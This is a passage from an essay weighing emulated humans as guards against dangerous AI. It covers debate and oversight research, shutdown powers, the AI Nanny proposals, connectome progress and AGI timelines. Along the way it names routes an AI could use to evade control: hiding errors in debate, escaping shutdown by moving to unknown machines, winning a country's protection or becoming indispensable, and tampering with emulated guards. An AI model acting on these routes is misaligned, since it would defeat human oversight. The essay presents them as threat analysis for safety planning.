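A guard who can't judge a whole plan can check it in parts. The guard asks what each page would do, and an assistant divides the difficult pages into smaller questions until each one is simple enough to answer. Hundreds of copies of the guard can answer different questions at the same time. But harmless parts can combine into something dangerous, like the fifty copied files in the earlier example, and whoever divides up the plan also decides which combinations the guards examine.

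Another method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one claims that a plan is safe and supports this with a million steps of reasoning. The other says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, since 2^20 is about a million, and the judge only has to check that step.

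This works if the honest debater can find the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater might prevent that by building a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater can then say only that something must be wrong somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error.

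Early experiments with debate were promising. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But this result may not carry over to emulated guards, because the judges only lacked information, while the guards would be weaker reasoners than the AI. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks that year and found that debate worked better than hearing from a single adviser. It improved on judges answering alone mainly when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see.

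In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied gaps in ability more directly. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other, and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability. They allowed for a chain of intermediate systems, each overseeing a slightly stronger one.

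| Game | Estimated success of the weaker overseer |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Under the chess formula used earlier, a player 400 points behind should score about 9%, so debate, unlike the other games, helped a great deal. A success rate of 52% is still far too low for guards who must fail less than once in a hundred attempts. Emulated judges would have more time than these overseers did, which would help them follow a long debate but might not help them understand a point beyond their ability.

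### The power to turn it off

Once the guards know that an AI is dangerous, somebody with legal authority has to order a shutdown, and somebody with access to the machines has to carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing. If every registered chip is in a monitored building, the operator can cut the power to all of them from one place. Governments could also stop new chips from reaching the AI by halting production at a handful of factories.

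Large data centres have batteries and generators, so cutting the power line isn't enough to shut them down, and an AI that controls the building's computers might ignore a command sent over the network. The guards would need people on site with a manual switch. Keeping two inspectors at every data centre above 10 megawatts at all hours would take about ten people per site, allowing for shifts and leave. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centres worldwide, so this would take 3,350 to 13,250 people, fewer than many cities employ as police. Covering the 10,000 to 30,000 sites that could hold at least a hundred H100s would take up to 300,000 people.

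Current laws don't give anyone this much power. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. That would take the product off the market but wouldn't affect copies on stolen computers. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. The governor vetoed it, and the law the state adopted a year later doesn't include that requirement.

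Emulations could draft a treaty in an afternoon, but biological politicians would still have to agree to it. The politicians would also have to decide in advance when a guard may act without asking permission, because a guard that had to wait for a court would lose the advantage of its speed. An AI can defeat shutdown powers by moving to machines that the guards don't know about, by finding a country to protect it, or by making itself so useful to hospitals and power stations that nobody dares to turn it off.

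### One guardian for the whole world

Some people have proposed putting all these powers in one system. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagined a non-human AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots, along with factories, cars and buildings. It would prevent dangerous technology for 200 years while people worked out how to create something better, then hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

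Goertzel argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that technology lets smaller and smaller groups cause enormous damage, and that governments are too slow to keep up. He wanted the AI Nanny to have strong built-in inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would also have to listen when thoughtful people told it that it had misunderstood its goals, though he admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. The abstract of a later version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, includes the possibility of holding back superhuman AI forever.

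Turchin objects that an AI this intelligent would be nearly as hard to control as the AI it is meant to prevent. He would give the job to an emulated human instead. The project would choose a volunteer willing to be copied many times and restarted often, train them in science, programming and moral philosophy, and then scan their brain. He would prefer a council of several such people to a single ruler. He also warns that a candidate who seems ideal might be a psychopath who hides it well.

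Narrow AI programs around the emulation would record its thoughts, keep its emotions within limits, reward useful behaviour, watch for mental illness and prevent anyone from copying it without permission. Turchin thinks the emulation couldn't hide its thoughts, because people think in an inner dialogue that a program could record. But much human thought isn't in words, and extracting even the words from a simulated brain would require interpretability methods that nobody has. Regulating the emulation's emotions could also change its values, as other edits can.

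Goertzel and Turchin disagree about whether an emulated human would make a safer guardian than a designed AI. Goertzel says that power corrupts humans because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. This counts against an emulated guardian, which would have human psychology. He also thought an AI copied from the brain would be harder to turn into a Nanny, because its designers wouldn't understand how it represents its goals. Turchin replies that people know the human brain better than any AI and can test an emulation extensively. His reply is weaker now, since language models have become easier to inspect than brains. Goertzel's argument has a similar weakness, because developers currently can't write fixed goals into the AI systems they train.

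The 200 years would also be hard for an emulation. Even if it ran only five times faster than a human, it would have to stay trustworthy for 1,000 subjective years, or be restarted repeatedly and lose its memories each time.

### Do the assistants bring the original problem back?

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any powerful AI safe. Goertzel considered a Nanny easier, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. That removes one hard problem but leaves several others. For example, to avoid actions most people would oppose, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of something they had never heard of.

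Turchin's narrow assistants avoid this only if they stay narrow. Suppose the guards use a program that flags unusual network traffic, and the AI they are watching learns to make its traffic look normal. The guards then need an assistant that can work out what the AI might be planning. That assistant has to understand plans about as well as the AI does, so the guards now have two systems whose goals they need to check. This needn't happen with assistants that write proofs or repair software, because a simple program can check a proof however clever its author was.

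Guards could try to get around the problem by trusting a slightly smarter assistant, using it to check an even smarter one, and so on. If each check is right 95% of the time, a chain of ten checks has about a 60% chance of being right throughout. Shorter chains need bigger jumps in ability, which make each check less reliable. Emulations would be a good first link because people would understand them better than they understand an AI, but using them wouldn't make the later links safer.

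### Surveillance and tyranny

Both guardians depend on watching the whole world. Turchin thinks the most likely version would be a secret service with narrow AI and the resources of a nuclear superpower. He admits that secret services don't share the values of humanity as a whole, and that one would probably gain global control through illegal operations.

A system that watches people would flag many innocent ones. Suppose 1,000 people out of eight billion are building a dangerous AI, and the system flags 99% of them along with one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag eight million innocent people, about 8,000 for every guilty one. Whoever controlled it could also use it against journalists and political opponents. Goertzel's safeguard against unpopular actions wouldn't help a minority that most people disliked. A guardian told to prevent any technology that threatens its work might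 ban private communication, or the tools people would need to remove the guardian.

Goertzel compares the Nanny to government, which he also dislikes but considers necessary. People can usually vote a government out or outlive it, though, and they could do neither with a guardian that controls the robots and doesn't age.

Watching data centres is much less dangerous, because they are few and private life doesn't happen in them. An inspector who can enter 1,325 buildings and count chips learns almost nothing about anyone's opinions. Inspecting only these buildings works as long as a dangerous AI needs a large building. If better algorithms allowed it to fit in a shipping container, inspectors would have to enter tens of thousands of ordinary businesses. If home computers became enough, inspectors would have to monitor billions of devices, and the difference between chip tracking and Turchin's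 world police would mostly disappear. Slowing the spread of dangerous algorithms would therefore protect privacy as well as safety.

### Which tools fit which job

| Tool | Preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI | Watching and stopping an existing AI | Solving alignment beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking chips and training runs | Essential against large projects, weak against small ones | Locates big clusters but can miss a few stolen chips | Gains time by delaying rivals |
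| Interpretability | Little use without access to the AI | Can reveal deception or hidden goals, with many false alarms | Essential for checking whether a method worked |
| Formal verification | Protects the tracking system | Protects the guards' computers and the AI's enclosure | Useful if somebody can specify safe behaviour |
| Narrow AI assistants | Search satellite images and trade records | Choose what guards read and repair software flaws | Speed up experiments and proofs |
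| Splitting problems and debate | Little use | Help guards judge plans they couldn't have made | Help researchers judge results they couldn't have produced |
| Legal powers and physical shutdown | Essential | Essential while the AI is on known machines | Needed only to delay rivals |

All of these tools would be useful even without emulations. Biological inspectors can count chips and operate switches, and AI already repairs software and writes proofs more cheaply than an emulated programmer would. Emulations would add most to interpretability and to judging debates, where progress depends on careful human attention. The chip registry and the shutdown powers would have to be in place before the guards started work, because they take years to set up and fast thinking would do little to shorten that.

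## Would emulated humans arrive before the AI they are meant to stop?

Nobody has yet fully emulated even a worm. If AGI arrives before emulated humans do, the emulations will be too late to solve alignment beforehand, and they may be too late for the other jobs as well.

### What the worm's map left out

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. Researchers published its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons send commands to the body without receiving sensory signals from it.

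The map left out much of what a model needs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have measured only a small share of the worm's ion channels, the pores that shape a neuron's signals, and have recorded only about half of its neurons at once. One team stimulated neurons with light and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to.

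A map of a human brain would have the same gaps. But the long delay doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Very few people have worked on it (Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly), and researchers couldn't control the worm's neurons with light until 2005.

### The fruit fly's brain and Eon's virtual fly

Researchers have made faster progress with the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) mapped all 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain and about 50 million synapses between them. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the map into a working model. It uses the simpler of the two neuron models in the earlier hardware estimates. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their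 connection. The researchers tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain.

Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The wiring map therefore contains information about behaviour.

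They also compared the model with live flies. Of the 106 types of neuron tested, 14 made a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly identified 10 of these and wrongly included one other type. That result is more informative than the model's overall accuracy of 95%, because always predicting no movement would have been 87% accurate. The model can't learn, and it leaves out the chemicals that change how a fly behaves when it is hungry or frightened.

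In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Eon Systems' later technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes a combination of existing models, including Shiu's, with many simplifications.

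| Part of the virtual fly | What came from real flies | What engineers added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain | The 2024 connectome | One simple rule for every neuron |
| Vision | The wiring of the visual system | Trained settings, which so far have little effect on behaviour |
| Body | An X-ray scan of a fly | Simulated joints and physics |
| Walking | Examples of how flies walk | Controllers trained to imitate them |
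| Link from brain to body | The known roles of a few command neurons | Hand-chosen rules that turn their activity into speed or steering |

Eon compares the link to driving a car. Activity in the brain model works the steering wheel and pedals, and the trained controllers do the rest. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body.

About two weeks later, a group led by the biologist Bing Brunton connected a model of the worm's brain to a virtual fly body. They trained another network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so the realistic walking came from the training and isn't evidence that the brain model was right. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body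 this way might produce a walking fly.

The Transmitter reports that Eon joined its parts with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but Eon's own post describes hand-chosen rules. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that by mid-October Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper that could settle such questions. Shiu, who now runs engineering at Eon, accepts that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

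A human emulation could mislead its builders in the same way. If they used a language model to turn a poor brain model's activity into speech, the emulation might talk fluently and sensibly about its loyalty, but most of the good sense would come from the language model.

Some of the missing fly data now exists. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) describes a map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers could use this measured wiring to replace some of the trained walking controllers.

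### From a fly to a mouse to a human

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping them would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing errors another $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by an author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, now estimates about five years and $100 million.

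The lower estimate depends on three recent advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which lets them trace neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. They can also label neurons with combinations of proteins, so each neuron lights up in its own colour. Google's PATHFINDER software can correct many of the tracing errors that people used to correct by hand.

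At $100 million, a map of the mouse brain would cost $1.43 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the worm. The $100 million estimate therefore depends on costs falling another 70-fold. Mapping a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, would require a further large reduction in the cost per neuron.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse map | Human map |
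| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43 | $100 million | $123 billion |
| 1 cent | $700,000 | $860 million |

The human figures are probably too low, because a human brain has more than twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain. The largest human sample mapped so far in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

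Suppose a mouse project starts in 2027 and takes five years, and scanning capacity then doubles every year. A human brain has about 2,900 times the volume of a mouse brain, so capacity would have to grow for 11 or 12 years before anyone could scan a human brain in five years. That scan would finish in the late 2040s, or around 2060 if capacity doubled every two years. These dates roughly fit the Asimov Press essay's estimate that the first human emulation will arrive "likely in the next few decades".

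The builders would then have a map, but they would still need to know how each neuron behaves. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, around 1% of its brain. In humans they can record only tiny regions, usually during medical treatment. The 2025 report therefore proposes learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, and then applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody has shown that this would work for a human. The builders would also have to find out how human neurons change during learning, and connect the brain model to a body.

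In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) doubts that scans of dead tissue and laboratory experiments can supply enough detail. He thinks emulation will probably need nanoscale probes that could record activity inside synapses throughout a living brain. If he is right, a project that only improves microscopes will stall, and the dates above are too early.

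Large simulations can make a human emulation look closer than it is. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly ten million neurons. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections, not a complete map of one mouse's brain. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons was based on even less information. Its creators estimated the wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which can't show individual cells. Both projects show that computers can run very large models, but neither produced a copy of a particular animal or person.

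### How soon AI might get there

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that trend continued from METR's March 2026 figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month by spring 2027, and a working year by mid-2028. It would still fail half of them, and real jobs are messier than test tasks, so these dates don't predict when AGI will arrive. But they suggest that AI could advance a lot before anyone finishes mapping a mouse brain.

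Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, the community forecast for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was October 2032. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

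AI companies expect faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Both companies benefit when investors think these advances are close. But the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

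If a human emulation arrived in 2048, it would come about 16 years after the Metaculus date and at about the same time as AGI on the institute's dates. But guards who are meant to solve alignment first would need a head start. An AI could also be dangerous well before it outperforms top professionals in every office job. Emulation probably comes first only if AI progress slows sharply, governments halt it for decades, or somebody finds a much faster way to build emulations.

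### Eth's three routes to AGI

Eth's comparison of three routes to AGI bears on whether more money for emulation research could change which arrives first. Developers could build AGI from the ground up by extending ordinary AI research, copy a particular person's brain, or build neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's working principles without copying any particular person.

Eth, following Bostrom, considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous. It would be as messy as a brain, so its designers would find it hard to give it the goals they chose, and it wouldn't inherit any particular person's compassion. He drew a J-shaped curve in which an AI's expected safety first falls as the AI becomes more brain-like and messier, then rises above the starting point once the AI is close enough to a real person to share human values.

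Bostrom had an argument against putting emulation first. People would eventually build a more powerful non-human AI anyway, so they would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that the first transition could make the second safer. Let e be the chance of getting through the arrival of emulations safely, a the chance that emulations then develop AGI safely, and h the chance that biological humans do so without them. Emulation first is better if

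e × a > h

If e is 90% and h is 60%, emulations would need to raise the chance of developing AGI safely from 60% to more than 67%.

Eth thought emulations could do this because they would think faster and people would try to copy intelligent and ethical humans. They could also give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from. He argued that a bad emulation would be less dangerous than a bad AGI, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. That comparison is weak because emulations, unlike biological humans, could make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. Eth also acknowledged that competition between emulations could lead companies to choose profitable workers over ethical ones and neglect safety.

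Eth supported faster emulation research only if it didn't raise the chance that neuromorphic AI would come first. He expected nanoscale probes to meet this condition, because emulation needs them more than neuromorphic AI does. The probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to AGI built from the ground up, but Eth assumed that emulation and neuromorphic AI would arrive closer together, so the probes would be more likely to change which of those two came first. The 2026 forecasts make this less relevant, because if ordinary AI research is decades ahead of both, emulation would still come second even if it beat neuromorphic AI.

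### Would partial success help the wrong project?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argue that emulation research does harm if it only partly succeeds. Researchers will probably learn to emulate a small piece of cortex, or the way a neuron changes over several hours, before they can emulate a whole person. An AI company could use these partial results immediately. On this view, a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

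Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50% if ordinary AGI comes first, 30% if neuromorphic AI comes first and 70% if emulation comes first. Suppose also that a research programme raises emulation's chance of coming first from 2% to 4% and neuromorphic AI's from 8% to 16%, while ordinary AGI's falls from 90% to 80%. The overall chance of a good outcome then falls from 48.8% to 47.6%, even though emulation is twice as likely to come first. Given these chances of a good outcome, the programme helps only if it raises emulation's chance of coming first by more percentage points than it raises neuromorphic AI's.

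One reply is Sandberg and Koene's point that researchers can copy a brain without learning its algorithms. The critics take this most seriously for brain mapping, because a map doesn't show how a brain learns. But an emulated guard must be able to learn, so researchers would still have to discover the brain's learning rules, the results an AI company would most want.

A secret project might not be able to keep those results to itself, because it would need large numbers of neuroscientists, engineers and suppliers for many years, and some of them would eventually leave for other jobs. Just knowing that a method works would help a rival. The critics also cite Flourish, a company they say has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm, as evidence that somebody would use whatever leaked.

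Defenders can answer that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. The critics reply that it hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer much. That could be true, but AI companies are now improving their systems quickly without it, so each new discovery about the brain has to compete with methods that already work. This makes the spillover from neuroscience to AI less worrying than it would have been in 2017. The same progress also makes emulations less likely to arrive in time to help.

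*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Mineault and colleagues, suggests training AI on recordings of brain activity, building AI with more brain-like senses, and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside AI systems. If these ideas work, partial results from neuroscience could improve safety even if no one emulates a complete person. But a brain-like sense of sight could also make an AI more capable, so the review doesn't answer the critics' objection. Methods for inspecting AI seem the safest investment, since they don't require putting a brain's algorithms into a new system.

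### Having AI build the emulations

Advanced AI might make emulations arrive sooner by building them itself. AI already traces neurons through brain images, and it can help with the modelling. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that a master's student used GPT-6 to get the mapped fly flying in *Minecraft* in two days. The brain map took ten years. The project shows how fast AI can connect existing parts, but it doesn't show that AI can supply missing measurements.

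Slow laboratory work would limit even a brilliant AI, as it would limit fast emulations. If building microscopes, scanning tissue and experimenting on living animals takes ten years, instant thinking won't shorten that. The AI might design faster microscopes or need fewer experiments, but people would then have to rely on its judgement about which experiments to skip.

People would also have to trust the AI not to tamper with the guards' minds. It could try to make the guards loyal to itself by altering some of a brain's 10^15 connections. Suppose it altered one in a million, or a billion in total. If people checked 10,000 random connections against the original images, they would have about a 1% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, they would have to check three million, which 25 people could do in a year at one minute per connection. But if the AI needed to alter only one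 connection in a billion, a 95% chance of finding one would take 25,000 people a year.

Like the flawed emulations in Shulman's plan, the AI could hide a deliberate mistake. It might only need to change the learning rules, not the map, and nobody has a correct set of human learning rules to compare them with. Two AIs from different companies could check each other's work, but both might learn the same mistakes from the same scientific papers.

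If people had an AI they could trust with this work, they could ask it to guard against dangerous AI directly. The plan makes the most sense with narrow AI that can trace neurons or design microscopes but can't form plans of its own. Such AI could save years of work on mapping the brain, but people would still have to do much of the research on how the brain learns.

### Imitating a person without a scan

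Another shortcut, which developers could take now, is to train an AI to behave like a particular person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

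That is impressive after two hours of conversation, but survey questions are mostly about familiar things. A guard might have to decide whether to disconnect a hospital because an AI may be hiding in its computers. An imitation can give the person's usual answers about honesty and hospitals and still decide this case in a way the person never would. The diary model in the first section has the same problem with memories the diarist never wrote down.

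More data would help. A microphone that recorded everything a person said for 50 years, at 16,000 words a day, would capture about 290 million words. At ten bits of information per word, that is roughly three billion bits, or one bit for every 340,000 connections in the brain. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because many connections may have nothing to do with a person's values and a language model already contains a lot of information about people in general. But very different minds could still produce the same recordings, and some of those minds would be dangerous.

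Brain recordings could rule out some of those minds, because a model that has to predict both a person's words and their brain activity must match the person in more ways. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, although it is unclear whether the plan is feasible or useful. Scanners that are safe for healthy volunteers combine the activity of many thousands of neurons in each measurement, so training still has to fill in most of the detail.

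Whatever fills those gaps doesn't come from the person. By the first section's definition, an imitation is a non-human AI, even if the person's family can't tell the difference. Developers would have to check its goals as they would any other AI's, so it lacks the main advantage of emulation, which is that copying the brain also copies the person's values. An imitation could still be useful. For example, an imitation of an experienced inspector could flag transcripts that the inspector would probably want to read, but it shouldn't have the authority to act on them by itself.

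### What would be left to do after AGI

If a misaligned AGI had already taken control, it would have little reason to let anyone build emulated guards. If the first AGI were safe, or people could contain it, emulations that arrived later might still be useful. Developers would probably go on to build stronger systems, each of which could bring new dangers, and emulations could help people check them. But they would compete with trusted AI assistants that might cost a thousandth as much to run.

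Emulations would have an advantage in work where it matters that a human does it. Suppose two governments let their AIs negotiate a treaty, and the AIs produce a draft that needs an answer within an hour. A biological minister could barely read it in that time. An emulated minister running a hundred times faster would have about four days to study it, ask questions and object. Voters would have to decide beforehand whether to accept an emulation's signature, because an emulation would not inherit the minister's right to hold office.

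Emulations could also test what an AI has learned about human values. An AI might predict that people would approve of a new kind of society after living in it for fifty years. Emulated volunteers running at five times human speed could live through those fifty years in a simulation in ten calendar years, then report whether they approved. Their verdict might be wrong, especially if the experience had changed what they cared about, but people wouldn't have to rely only on the AI's prediction.

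The Asimov Press author first studied emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but has become less certain of that motive because AI is developing so fast. The author now gives more weight to uses that don't depend on emulation arriving before AGI, such as testing treatments for mental illness on a computer before trying them on patients.
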